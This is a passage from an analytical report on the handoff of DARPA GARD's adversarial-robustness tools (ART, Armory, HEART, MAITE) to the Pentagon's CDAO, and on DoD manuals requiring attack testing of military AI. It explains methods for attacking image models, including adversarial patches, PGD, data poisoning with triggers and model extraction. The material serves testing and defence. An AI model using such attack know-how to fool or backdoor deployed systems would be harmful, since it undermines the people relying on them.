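The results are more useful for planning a test. They suggest that testers should record how much of the image a patch fills, since this strongly affected success. A patch in a satellite image covers very few pixels. The smallest patch in Armory's satellite tests measured 50 by 50 pixels and cut mAP from 0.28 to 0.14. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, that patch is 15 metres wide, which is bigger than a tank. The result is therefore more relevant to a painted roof or a tarpaulin than to Turek's sticker.

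Sensors are a bigger obstacle. A thermal camera records heat, so it may not pick up a coloured pattern, and there is no reason to expect ink on card to fool radar. In Armory's radar scenario, the attacker changes the data directly, without building anything. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), the closest recent work to a drone's view, uses cars on a side street and in a car park. Its digital tests left out the car park because patches on neighbouring cars interfered with one another, a problem that would also arise with a column of military vehicles.

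Testers would therefore still have to repeat the work on the military model. MITRE's method of sending many people to many places would be a good starting point if they also took some harmless patches for comparison.

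## The handoff to the Chief Digital and AI Office: JATIC, the new Armory and HEART

The handoff to CDAO was gradual. When Turek announced in March 2024 that DARPA had given CDAO some of GARD's tools, CDAO had been showing one of them to testers for about 19 months. CDAO adopted software that was already public, paid two of the companies that had developed it to adapt it, and left out much of what GARD had built.

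### The transfer by date

In August 2022, CDAO's head of testing presented a plan for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible programs for testing AI models across the Department of Defense, in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022). One part, the "T&E Factory", would hold tools for testing a model in isolation, and Elliott's slides label Armory a current capability of this factory. CDAO could include Armory without a formal transfer because it had been open-source software from the start.

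The slides also cover VORTEX, a Johns Hopkins tool for testing models that analyse video, which had supported tests on several of the department's AI programmes. The Armory slide lists the tool's developers and features but no programme that had used it. Elliott ended by asking the audience how AI programmes were handling testing and whether CDAO's tools were useful to them.

Two Six began adapting Armory for JATIC in 2023. It copied the GARD code and developed the copy on a closed server, because CDAO had not decided how JATIC should handle open-source software. In its strategy document, the company said it had expected the copy to "diverge radically" from the original, and that it had. It asked JATIC's leaders to let the new version publicly replace the old one by the end of the year, under the package name armory-library, and promised at least one release a quarter. In the meantime, the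 developers called it "charmory".

The work was always at least partly public. The *armory-library* page on piwheels, a catalogue of Python packages, lists three early versions from August 2023. Version 23.12, the planned December release, followed on 6 December.

By February 2024, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* listed 11 tools for JATIC, including IBM's ART and Two Six's Armory. CDAO had limited JATIC to testing models rather than whole systems, and was starting with models that classify images or find objects in them. Tools for testing models could serve many missions, whereas later tests require knowledge of the particular mission.

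Turek's announcement came the following month. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon had planned in its budget documents to transfer GARD's work to other parts of the department during fiscal 2024. Turek called CDAO a natural partner because it could spread the tools throughout the department.

### What CDAO received

The code is the easiest part of the handoff to trace and perhaps the least valuable. ART and Armory are both open source, so a foreign army could download the same code that CDAO received.

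CDAO also hired the tools' developers. The project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* acknowledges DARPA's GARD contract and a separate Army contract for JATIC, while IBM's *HEART-library Documentation* acknowledges a CDAO contract for IBM's military version of ART. The numbers of the two JATIC contracts end in 2035 and 2037, which suggests that the government hired both companies in the same round. Research software often goes unmaintained when its funding ends and its authors move on, so keeping the same developers was worth the money.

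It is less clear that CDAO received GARD's defences. Turek told the audience that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that CDAO had "some of those tools and capabilities". But the new Armory's description gives JPEG compression as its example of a defence, and IBM's tutorial for testers uses compression and mentions adversarial training. Both methods are older than GARD, and compression is the standard defence that GARD's teams were supposed to outperform. DARPA required source code from all its teams, so it may have passed their defences to CDAO privately, but none of these defences appears in the public descriptions of the two packages.

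The new Armory also seems to lack GARD's test scenarios. It loads public datasets such as ImageNet and COCO, and the engineer decides what to test. DARPA couldn't hand over military images or results on military models, because it had excluded both from GARD. It had no pass mark to offer either, because its goals measured research progress.

### Why Two Six rewrote Armory

The GARD version of Armory was for comparing researchers' defences, so it kept the data, model and attack fixed while the defence changed. An engineer on a military programme has one model, usually on an existing software platform, and wants to know how it fails. Running a standard task on someone else's photographs doesn't help much in finding those failures.

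The old software also had to run directly on the host computer because it started its own containers, according to the instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. That makes it a poor fit for a platform that runs everything in containers. CDAO wanted JATIC's tools to work inside the platforms where programmes train and track their models, because teams retrain models often and need to repeat the tests each time.

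Two Six therefore removed most of the old structure. Safety CLI's *What's Changed* reproduces a change log with the entry "delete almost everything from src/armory", referring to the main code folder. Two Six Labs' *armory-library* (2023) describes the result as a deliberately small library that engineers call from their own programs.

| | GARD's Armory | armory-library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main purpose | Compare defences on standard tasks | Test a model in the engineer's own program |
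| How a test starts | A configuration file and one command | Python code that the engineer writes |
| Where it runs | A container that Armory starts | The engineer's existing environment |
| Data | Packaged scenarios | Public datasets or the engineer's own |
| Attacks | Evasion and poisoning | Evasion, with poisoning planned |
| Record of results | Files in an output folder | A log in MLflow, a common tool for tracking experiments |

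A typical run tests the model on ordinary inputs, then under attack, then under attack with a defence. Engineers can also add their own metrics, apply several changes to an image in sequence, and map the areas that most influenced the model's answer. Two Six added adversarial patches in the February 2024 release.

This flexibility makes results harder to compare. Testers who shared a GARD configuration file ran the same test. Engineers now write their own code, so their tests may differ, although they can compare their settings in the MLflow log. A programme office can still use the library to check whether this month's model is more robust than last month's. If the department wanted to compare models from two competing contractors, somebody would have to set the same data and attack for both, as the old Armory did.

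The loss of poisoning tests is harder to justify on practical grounds, since a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary accuracy test. But it fits JATIC's early focus, because a poisoning test requires control of the training process, which an engineer who receives a finished model from a contractor may not have.

### MAITE and the problem of incompatible tools

JATIC's tools come from several companies and laboratories, and software from different developers seldom works together without conversion code. JATIC's solution is Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE’s Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* explains that a given model can probably run on a given dataset, with a given alteration and metric, but only after somebody writes code to connect them, and that this code is often fragile and poorly documented.

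If every model and test tool uses its own format, testers might need a converter for each pair, or 20 for four models and five tools. With a shared format, each model and tool needs only one adapter, or nine in total.

MAITE defines five kinds of component:

- A dataset supplies individual items, each with an input, the correct answer and some descriptive data.
- A data loader groups the items into batches.
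- An augmentation takes a batch and returns an altered one.
- A model takes a batch of inputs and returns its answers.
- A metric compares those answers with the correct ones.

The standard specifies the names of each component's required functions and the types of data they accept and return. Software with the right functions qualifies even if it isn't built on MAITE's code, and an automatic type checker can confirm that the functions match before a test runs. The checker can't confirm that the data follows the conventions the tester expects. For example, it may accept images on the wrong brightness scale, which can make an attack far too weak.

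Suppose a tester has an object detector and 500 labelled drone photographs. The test might go as follows:

1. The tester writes one adapter for the detector and one for the photographs.
2. MAITE's `evaluate` function runs the detector on the photographs and calculates its mAP, which is 0.60.
3. The tester adds blur from the Natural Robustness Toolkit, a program by the software company Kitware that imitates problems with real sensors. The score is 0.45.
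4. The tester replaces the blur with an attack from HEART, IBM's military version of ART. The score is 0.10.
5. The tester gives the same detector and photographs to Kitware's Explainable AI Toolkit, which maps the parts of a picture that influenced each detection.

Because the detector, photographs and metric are the same in each test, the tester can conclude that the attack caused the drop from 0.60 to 0.10. These scores are invented, but the connections between the tools are real. Kitware's *MAITE Interoperability* explains how to use the company's image alterations as MAITE augmentations, and its *JATIC* describes fitting its explanation tool to the same protocols. CDAO also planned to offer RAVEN, a ready-made platform for organisations that had nowhere to run such tests.

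The shared standard, MAITE, began in May 2023 as "jatic-toolbox" and took its present name that December. In March 2024 its developers redesigned the protocols in response to users' experience, and code written for the earlier version stopped working, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Changelog*. They made more changes in June and November, so a tool that worked with MAITE in early 2024 might need several updates to work with it today.

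### What HEART keeps from ART

ART's 39 attack modules could easily confuse a non-specialist. The Hardened Extension of ART (HEART) is a smaller selection for people who test models for the Department of Defense. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* organises the methods by whether someone could carry out the attack physically, what kind of change it makes, and whether it is white-box or black-box.

HEART has detailed reference cards for PGD and for patches. IBM's *Attack Cards* says they give descriptions, metrics and information on how well each attack scales. HEART also has guides to black-box attacks and AutoAttack. According to DATAWorks, IBM emphasised drones and surveillance when it presented HEART to military testers. Patches and small pixel changes are a sensible place to start for those uses. But HEART's attack package covers only evasion, as does the new Armory, so testers who want to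 look for backdoors have to go back to ART or the old GARD software.

HEART fits attacks into MAITE by treating them as augmentations. An ordinary augmentation such as blur needs only an image, but an attack such as PGD also needs a model to calculate its gradient. The tester therefore supplies a model twice, once when setting up the attack and again when calling `evaluate`, and the software doesn't require the two to be the same. A tester might use different models deliberately to try a transfer attack, but one who does so by accident will probably get a score that is too high.

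An attack in HEART also returns metadata, which IBM presents as a form of quality assurance. For a patch attack, the metadata includes the patch and a mask showing the area it occupies. A second tester can inspect or reuse the patch instead of relying on a single score.

IBM's *Glossary* defines terms that a contract might otherwise leave vague. It distinguishes robust accuracy, which is measured over all inputs, from "adversarial accuracy", which is measured only over inputs the model got right before the attack. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right normally and 45 of those 90 right under attack, its robust accuracy is 45 per cent and its adversarial accuracy is 50 per cent. It also defines "attack failure", when an attack runs to the end but performs poorly, for instance because it took too few steps. IBM makes checking for this a key responsibility of the tester.

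The guide to patches, IBM's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, also warns that a patch can hide an object just by covering it. In one of IBM's examples, a 150-by-150-pixel patch in the middle of the picture covers some objects. A tester can check for this by repeating the test with a plain square of the same size in the same place, the kind of comparison that MITRE's APRICOT photographs lacked.

IBM provides an application for people who write little code, built with Gradio, a toolkit for making simple web pages that run models. CDAO aimed to help testers without AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution", which seems achievable for running well-known attacks. The remaining 10 or 20 per cent includes adaptive attacks, without which a tester can't tell much about whether a defence works.

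### One assessment of a drone-image detector

HEART's main lesson, IBM's *Drone Object Detection (DoD) Tutorial*, follows a fictional test engineer called Amelia, who works on drones for the Department of Defense. It is for beginners who already know Python and machine learning, and is the most detailed public example of a HEART assessment.

In the first part, IBM's *DoD Tutorial*, Amelia loads a detector called DETR-ResNet50 and five photographs from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images. The detector's list of everyday objects includes cars and trucks but not tanks.

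Amelia first measures the detector without an attack and gets an mAP of 1, the highest possible score, which she takes as confirmation that the detector works properly. But the answer key consists of the detector's own detections, limited to those with confidence above 90 per cent, so it would score 1 even if it had missed half the vehicles in the pictures. Such a key can be used to measure how much an attack changes the detector's output, but an acceptance test would need labels made by people.

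Amelia then attacks the detector with PGD. IBM sets the limit ε at 0.03 and the step size at 0.01 but allows only one step. Since ART's PGD starts from the original image by default, no pixel value can change by more than 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels out of 255. The attack is effectively FGSM with a third of the stated limit. It could count as an attack failure under the glossary's definition.

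Even so, the mAP falls to 0.085. In the example pictures, the detector detects a person where there is nobody, misses many objects and labels signs and trucks as snowboards. This is good evidence that the detector is fragile, because a stronger attack should do at least as much damage.

The evidence for the defence is much weaker. Amelia adds JPEG compression at quality 25, and IBM reports that the mAP rises to 0.274. At face value, compression has recovered about a fifth of the loss:

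(0.274 − 0.085) / (1 − 0.085) ≈ 0.21

IBM acknowledges that the attack should have targeted the defended detector. Amelia instead builds the attack on the undefended detector and tests the defended one, the mismatch that MAITE's design permits, because the gradient doesn't pass through the compression software. The usual workaround is to ignore the compression when calculating the gradient.

More seriously, after the attack the printed code replaces the saved detections with the detector's output on the attacked pictures, and the next part of the tutorial uses that output as the answer key. If a tester runs the code in order, 0.274 measures how closely the defended detector's output matches the attacked output, including its mistakes. A perfect defence would probably score badly, since it would find the real trucks and not the snowboards. The two mAP figures therefore can't show how much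 the compression helped. In the example pictures, which are more informative, the snowboards disappear and some of the missed people and vehicles are detected again.

Amelia's final attack is a circular patch, 50 pixels across, near the corner of one photograph. IBM calls this an adaptive attack because compression is less likely to remove a patch than it is to remove faint changes across the whole picture. But the code builds the patch using the undefended detector, and never runs the detector on the patched photograph, with or without the defence. It draws the boxes from the original photograph on the patched one, so the result isn't evidence that the patch worked. The separate guide to patches does run the detector again, and its results show some differences.

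A tutorial is meant to teach a procedure, IBM used five pictures to save computing time, and these mistakes would be easy to correct. However, JATIC is meant to help people who might not notice them. A tester who swapped in a military model and kept the rest of the code would get precise numbers that meant very little. A useful test would need human labels, hundreds of pictures, enough PGD steps for the score to stop falling, and an attack built on the defended model.

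### Present state of the tools and of JATIC

Public records give this picture of the main packages:

| Package | Latest recorded release | Other signs of activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GARD's Armory | 0.18.2 | No code changes since January 2024, but 227 downloads in one month |
| armory-library | 24.6.1, June 2024 | Last recorded code change in July 2025; 61 downloads in a month that summer |
| HEART | 0.7.0, undated | Several releases since 0.4.4 |
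| MAITE | 0.9.2, after September 2025 | At least one other JATIC tool updated to match |

Armory-library looks neglected. Two Six had promised a release every quarter, but the package's piwheels page, updated in October 2025, showed none after June 2024. The *armory-library* entry in Depscope, another software catalogue, also gives 24.6.1 as the latest version and reports three downloads a week. According to Ecosyste.ms, three developers made 73 changes to the code in the year to July 2025, but anyone who installs the published package gets the 2024 version without them.

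HEART and MAITE seem to be in better condition. IBM's old package page, *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*, shows version 0.4.4, while its current documentation covers 0.7.0. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Welcome to MAITE's documentation!* dates version 0.9.0 to 24 September 2025, and the laboratory has since released 0.9.2. Kitware's release notes, *0.8.1*, show that it updated one of its JATIC packages for that version.

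JATIC still appears on CDAO's website. *Analytic Tools* says the programme serves the department's projects, research laboratories, companies and universities. *Testing and Evaluation*, part of a guide to preparing for AI, also refers readers to JATIC. Neither page names the individual tools, so they don't show whether Armory is still one of them. The February 2024 presentation is the clearest evidence that Armory was once included.

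JATIC's funding is equally hard to follow. In November 2024, Kitware announced in *CDAO JATIC* (2024) that the first phase was complete and that it had won a one-year, $2.2 million award for the second. Its work would support JATIC's efforts to move the tools into "more operational environments" and get more people in the department to use them, which implies that neither job was finished. ExecutiveGov (2025) includes JATIC in its account of CDAO's AI budget for fiscal 2025 but gets the programme's name wrong.

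HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows a request of $0.0 million for fiscal 2026 on one of CDAO's research budget lines. JATIC may still have funding, because the Pentagon often moves work between budget lines. The updates to MAITE and Kitware's software after September 2025 suggest some work continued. None of these sources gives a budget for JATIC as a whole, or for Armory or HEART.

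### What repository activity shows about military use

The download figures are a poor measure of how much each package is used. GARD's Armory had more monthly downloads than its replacement, armory-library, even though the instructions on Armory's front page are for everyone outside GARD to install the replacement. The two counts come from different months. Some of the Armory downloads may come from people following old instructions, or from automated systems that reinstall the package every time they run. But on a closed military network, one engineer might download a package once and copy it to a hundred machines.

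The number of commits, the individual changes that developers save to the code, can also be misleading. Two Six started the armory-library repository from a copy of GARD's, so its 2,985 commits include the earlier work and overstate the investment in CDAO's version. One developer, David Slater, has 458 commits in each repository.

The repository is better evidence of maintenance. A package with no releases since mid-2024 is a risk for a programme that plans to repeat a test for ten years, especially if MAITE and the machine-learning frameworks keep changing. ART's far higher download figures suggest that many people who want these attacks, possibly including defence contractors, get them directly from ART.

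By mid-2025 only five people had publicly reported issues with armory-library, and four of them were developers of the software. Thirteen people had done so for GARD's version. This suggests that the new Armory has few public users, but military testers may be reporting problems elsewhere. JATIC has a closed server for people with military, government or government research-centre email addresses, and Two Six planned to keep issues raised there off the public site.

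## The Pentagon's test manuals: what they require and which tools they name

CDAO can give programme managers free test software, but they do not have to use it unless a rule requires it. The main rule on attacks against military AI models is DoD Manual 5000.101, which the operational test office, DOT&E, issued in December 2024. It requires some programmes to test their systems against attack but lets them choose the tools.

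It covers operational and live-fire testing on every acquisition pathway, including secret special access programmes. GARD's tools are easiest to use in developmental testing, but the department's AI-specific advice for that stage is in guidebooks, which managers don't have to follow.

### When testers must attack a system

Four passages of the manual deal with attacks on models, and they differ in force:

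| Passage | Force | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General approach | Testing "will involve" it | Scientific methods for measuring a model's performance, with robustness to adversarial inputs as one example |
| Testing the AI model | Testing "may include" it | The model's performance under adversarial attack |
| Test plans | Plans "must" account for it | Conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, with malicious data poisoning as one example |
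| Live-fire testing | Testing "must" include it | Counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction |

In the passage on testing the model, DoD requires testers to examine the AI model but lists only what this "may include", so every item is optional. A test agency could measure a detector's accuracy on ordinary images, leave out adversarial examples and still comply with this passage.

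The live-fire passage is much firmer, but it is unclear how many programmes must follow it. Its heading refers to live-fire testing, while its text refers to the wider category of "full spectrum survivability and lethality testing". DOT&E's question-and-answer page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, explains that live-fire testing is only one part of full-spectrum testing, which also uses operational tests, developmental tests and real events. DOT&E keeps separate oversight lists for operational and live-fire testing, and the new policy doesn't put every programme on the live-fire list.

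The requirement to include the attacks may apply only to programmes that undergo live-fire testing, or to any AI system whose survivability the testers evaluate. The heading supports the narrower reading. Under that reading, an armoured vehicle that recognises targets automatically would probably be covered, but software that searches drone video at a headquarters might not be, even though an enemy has just as much reason to fool it. A cautious manager would ask DOT&E which reading applies.

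The manual applies to new programmes, and to older ones only when they update their test plans. DOT&E is introducing full-spectrum testing in phases, starting with whatever needs no new tests or resources and ending with new kinds of test. It gives no dates for these phases, but planned to time compliance to match the publication of guidebooks and examples.

Some managers may also be able to get a waiver. A programme can avoid live-fire tests of the complete system by showing that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and DOT&E acknowledges that managers might request waivers for tests of non-kinetic threats too. That argument would be weak for digital attacks, which testers can run cheaply on a copy of the model, but more plausible for a physical test that needs a range, an aircraft and a set of painted vehicles.

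Autonomous weapons must also comply with a separate rule, DoD Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that, before formal development begins, a review panel must confirm that there are plans to test the weapon in realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". Another review, before fielding, checks that the testing was adequate and complete.

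These reviews come closer to an acceptance test than anything in Manual 5000.101, because they tie testing to the decision on whether to field a weapon. But "adversarial action" could mean jamming, hacking or decoys, so a weapon might pass both reviews without anyone testing it with an adversarial example.

### What counts as an attack

The manual's glossary defines four of the five terms in the live-fire passage, and its definitions differ from those that researchers use:

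| Term | Definition in the manual | Usual meaning in research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | A deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system or make it give inaccurate results | Altering the input to a finished model |
| Data poisoning | Manipulating data used for training, validation or testing | Altering the data a model is trained on |
| Interrogation | Querying an AI system to obtain information or responses | A step in many black-box attacks |
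| Extraction | Using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data | Copying a model by querying it |
| Counter-AI techniques | None | A general term for attacks on AI |

The definition of evasion is broad enough to include a crew that drapes camouflage over its tank. The wider definition of poisoning is useful because tampering with test data can hide a model's faults. The definition of extraction seems to be a mistake. It describes ordinary data analysis, so a tester who took it literally could comply by running a routine program without attacking anything. DoD presumably meant the term as researchers use it, since it appears beside evasion and poisoning.

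The manual doesn't specify how strong an attack must be or set a minimum robustness score, so two programmes can both include evasion in their tests and report very different results. Suppose they test the same detector, which finds 90 per cent of vehicles when nobody attacks it. One programme uses a single-step attack with a tiny limit on changes to the input and reports 86 per cent, while the other runs PGD for hundreds of steps against the defended model and reports 15 per cent.

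DOT&E could object to the weaker test because the manual calls for scientific rigour and ties the scope of testing to the mission's risks. It is likely to object only for programmes it oversees.

### Kinds of AI outside the manual

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This includes the image classifiers and object detectors for which CDAO adapted GARD's tools. DoD excluded reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature, but these exclusions don't affect the tools' main use.

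The manual's limited scope matters for newer purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, reports that the department counted 378 uses of AI in February. Those that GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that plans and carries out tasks. The manual covers a target recogniser built with supervised learning, but it doesn't cover most agentic systems, because they rely on generative models. The department's general rules on operational testing still apply to those systems.

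One system can contain both kinds of model. A drone might use a supervised model to recognise vehicles and a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) to choose its route. The manual requires testers to consider each model and their combined effect, but doesn't explain what to do when only some are in scope. It is also inconsistent about generative AI. Test planners have to account for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

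The developmental guidebook also leaves most of this for later. In it, the Department of Defense describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy" and promises to cover it, along with more on reinforcement learning, in future editions.

### Access to the model

The manual thoroughly covers the access that white-box and adaptive attacks need. The programme manager must ensure that testers can see the training data and the model's technical specifications, and that the trained models and the rights to use them are available to the programme's test team. Test organisations are also supposed to help the manager write contracts that provide access to the model's design, its trained parameters and the settings used in training. The manual also lists access to the developer's computing environment, where testers should be able to find the code of any defence.

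However, the manual binds the department but not its suppliers. A company only has to hand over what its contract specifies, and the Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that standard contract language predates the recent growth in machine learning. A clause about "data" may not cover training data, and a clause about "software" may not cover the model. Contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, also start from a presumption that the government usually won't want to pay for data.

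A manager who discovers this after signing the contract may have only a black-box model to test, or may have to pay extra for the rest. Complying with the manual is therefore much easier for a manager who reads it before asking companies for proposals.

### Whether the manual is still in force

Manual 5000.101 was probably still in force in December 2026. The department's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications* (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's newer name), showed it with no amendments in a version that records changes to other manuals up to 10 July 2026. The corresponding list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still included the parent rule, Instruction 5000.98, in a version with entries up to 28 August.

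The rules for developmental testing are less settled. DOT&E describes Instruction 5000.98 as replacing Instruction 5000.89, a general testing rule from 2020, for operational and live-fire tests. But 5000.89 is still on the August 2026 list, and the department cites it as an authority for *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), which covers developmental testing for cyber threats. In the February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense referred to a forthcoming testing instruction under the temporary number 5000.DT, but the August 2026 list has no new 5000-series instruction on developmental testing.

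### Why the guidebook recommends attack testing

The guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives a good reason to run attack tests regardless of how likely an enemy is to attack. Testers usually try a system at selected points and estimate its performance between them. For example, they might fly an aircraft at several speeds and altitudes and assume that its behaviour changes smoothly from one to the next. A machine-learning model's output may change abruptly after a tiny change in the input, so good results at the tested points don't rule out serious failures between them.

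The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Ordinary test designs can measure the average, but for the worst case the guidebook recommends red-teaming in sequence, with testers using each result to choose the next test. PGD searches in much the same way. The guidebook also suggests mathematical methods that can sometimes put a limit on a model's worst errors, as the certificates in ART do.

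The guidebook advises testers to ask, as part of checking the training data, whether it is free of poisoning. It also advises them to assess how robust and brittle the trained model is before milestone decisions, when officials decide whether a programme may continue.

The Department of Defense is much less encouraging about fixed pass marks. It warns that setting evaluation criteria too early can interfere with development, because engineers may have to train several models before they find a suitable one. A badly chosen target can also distort the result. In the guidebook's example, a company rewarded for detecting chemical attacks produces a detector with so many false alarms that nobody can use it. A contract that rewarded only robust accuracy could similarly reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

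These warnings are sensible, but a manager who postpones the criteria for too long may have nothing to enforce when the finished model turns out to be fragile. The manager could require access and attack testing in the first contract, then set a minimum score once early tests show what is achievable.

### Which tools the documents name

Manual 5000.101 doesn't mention GARD, ART, Armory, HEART or JATIC. It names only one test aid, CDAO's Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit, a set of assessments and other resources that helps projects follow the department's ethical principles for AI. The manual refers testers to the toolkit for those principles and for fitting tests into a project's life cycle, but not for choosing attacks.

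The manual makes CDAO responsible for coordinating with other offices on "common tools and infrastructure" for testing AI. JATIC fits this description closely, but coordinating tools does not oblige any programme to use them. Test organisations must also automate their tests, including security tests, as far as possible. That gives them a reason to use software such as HEART, but a contractor's own scripts would meet the requirement equally well.

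CDAO may now find it easier to get its tools into the guidance. In August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to GAO. That under secretary's office also publishes the guidebooks on developmental testing.

In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense introduces CDAO's test frameworks and directs readers to the "(JATIC) Documentation Website" to find them. The department doesn't require or recommend JATIC's software there, or offer it as an example of a test tool.

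The guidebook's discussion of automated adversarial testing says that "several tools" exist and cites a 2022 work by Soklaski and colleagues, but names no product. It says all these tools need an approved simulation of the test environment. That may be true of tools that search whole missions for failures, but ART needs only a model and some inputs, such as photographs. A manager who relied on this passage might think attack testing is harder to start than it is.

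CDAO's April 2024 frameworks cover the model, the people who use it, its integration into a larger system and its performance in realistic missions. According to the guidebook's summary, the advice on models lists several possible methods, including red teaming and other adversarial testing, comparing two models and drawing on the tester's experience.

In its advice on integration, CDAO recommends that testers identify likely threats and the failures they could cause, write test cases for security, and use automated tests to look for new weaknesses. It cautions in the guidebook that building these threat models usually takes considerable money and expertise.

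The newest guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It has sections on adversarial testing, testing AI models and test resources. It describes itself as "not a directive", so managers may use tools other than those it suggests.

| Document | Binding? | Testing against attack | Where tools appear |
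| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual 5000.101 | Yes | Required in live-fire testing, optional in tests of the model | RAI Toolkit, for ethical principles; no GARD tool or JATIC |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | No | Recommended for finding worst-case behaviour | JATIC, as the website with CDAO's frameworks |
| CDAO's frameworks | No | An option for models; security tests recommended for integrated systems | On JATIC's website |
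| Guidebook on autonomous systems | No | Included as a test method | Sections on test resources |

### What a programme manager would have to do

Suppose a manager is starting a programme for a drone that finds vehicles with a supervised model, and DOT&E has put the drone on its live-fire list. To comply with the manual, the manager would need to do roughly the following:

1. Write access to the model, the training data and the developer's computing environment into the contract.
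2. Describe the model and its data in the test strategy, with metrics such as accuracy, precision (the share of reported vehicles that are real) and recall (the share of real vehicles that the model finds). The manual doesn't list robust accuracy among these, but the manager can add it.
3. Arrange for testers to keep a set of test data that the developer never sees.
4. Include all the attacks in the live-fire passage, and consider how an enemy could reach the data, the model and the sensors.
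5. Decide which changes will trigger new tests after the drone enters service.

The triggers in the last step could include newly published attacks as well as updates to the model.

The manager could carry out the attacks without any software from GARD:

| Attack | One way to test it without GARD's tools | Tools from GARD or JATIC that could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Fly over vehicles with camouflage or printed patterns, or write a PGD script | ART, HEART and both versions of Armory |
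| Data poisoning | Add a trigger and false labels to some training images, then train a copy of the model on them | ART and GARD's Armory |
| Interrogation | Query the model repeatedly and record what its answers reveal | ART |
| Extraction | Train a second model to imitate the first one's answers | ART |

For "counter-AI techniques", the manager would have to agree on a meaning with the testers.

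HEART and the new Armory, the versions CDAO paid for, would not be enough on their own, so a manager who wanted one library to cover most of the list would do better with the original ART.

Using one of these libraries for evasion attacks would still make sense, since testers can easily make mistakes when writing them from scratch. But the contractor might already have suitable software, and operational testers may be able to use its results.

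## Evidence of use in test programmes

Because the manuals let testers choose their own software, only test records can show whether anyone has used GARD's tools on a military system. A full record would include the system, the tool, the stage at which the test took place, the result, and any decision that depended on it.

Public accounts of the tools give much less evidence of use. In 2022 slides on JATIC, Elliott credited VORTEX with supporting real AI programmes but named none that Armory had supported. CDAO was evidently willing to mention use when it had some to report, so Armory had probably been used little or not at all by then. The slides predate HEART and the new Armory.

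In October 2023 MITRE advertised a student project to try out JATIC's tools on image classification and object detection. The students would judge whether the tools were relevant, consistent, easy to use and compatible with other software. IBM's drone lesson for HEART goes further by including scores, but the engineer in the lesson is fictional and the detector recognises everyday objects.

| Case | Tool | System | Stage | Result | Effect on a decision |
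| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDAO presentation, 2022 | Armory | None named | Listed as available | None given | None given |
| MITRE student project, 2023 | JATIC tools | None named | Trial of the software | None given | None given |
| IBM's drone lesson | HEART | Public detector and photographs | Tutorial | mAP fell from 1 to 0.085 | None, because the case is invented |

None of these amounts even to a meaningful pilot, which would involve running the tools on a real military model, perhaps with the developers' help. In routine use, programme offices would run the tools without that help whenever a model changed, and report the scores to whoever decides on fielding.

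Three cases are too few to conclude that no programme has used the tools. Reports from service test centres, contract files and papers from testing conferences are more likely to record real use than a catalogue or a tutorial. ART is also free, so a contractor can run it without telling the government.

The Maven Smart System would be an obvious candidate because GAO describes it as detecting and identifying objects in images and video, which is what HEART was built to test. Vincent reports that the department's leaders have ordered that Maven become a formal programme of record, with its own place in the budget and acquisition system. Such programmes normally need a test strategy, and Maven's could show whether anyone plans to test its detectors against attacks.

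### What the operational test office reported

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025, when the office had 173 systems on its oversight list. The chapter on test resources describes what the office wants for future tests, from replacement missile-tracking ships to better simulations of enemy air defences. It includes no request for software for attacking AI models, and neither this chapter nor the executive summary mentions ART, Armory, HEART or JATIC.

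That is some evidence that the tools were not a priority for the office as a whole. One programme's use of HEART would more likely appear in that programme's own entry or in a non-public report.

According to the summary, DOT&E approved 28 test strategies or master plans and 87 individual test plans during the year. It refused one master plan and one test plan, both because they lacked the resources to check that simulations were realistic enough. It often attached conditions to its approvals, and gaps in planning for non-kinetic threats were a common reason. DOT&E can therefore insist that testing include attacks on a model without blocking the whole programme.

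Attacks on conventional software still seem to dominate this kind of testing. DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not. The poor results were mainly due to vulnerability to cyberattack. DOT&E says testers examined cyber threats more often than the other non-kinetic threats it lists, which are electromagnetic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The comparison doesn't include attacks on AI models.

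The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for work on "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability", which DOT&E lists as complete in its annual report. The entry gives only a title and a status, but a report on that subject may well discuss adversarial examples and the tools for making them.

A research project elsewhere in the annual report uses machine learning to improve the infrared systems that warn aircraft of approaching missiles. In simulated engagements, the new algorithms identified known missile signatures faster and more accurately than those now in service. The tests did not include a deliberate attack on the model, so they can't show how well the algorithms would perform if an enemy who knew about them altered a missile's signature to avoid recognition.

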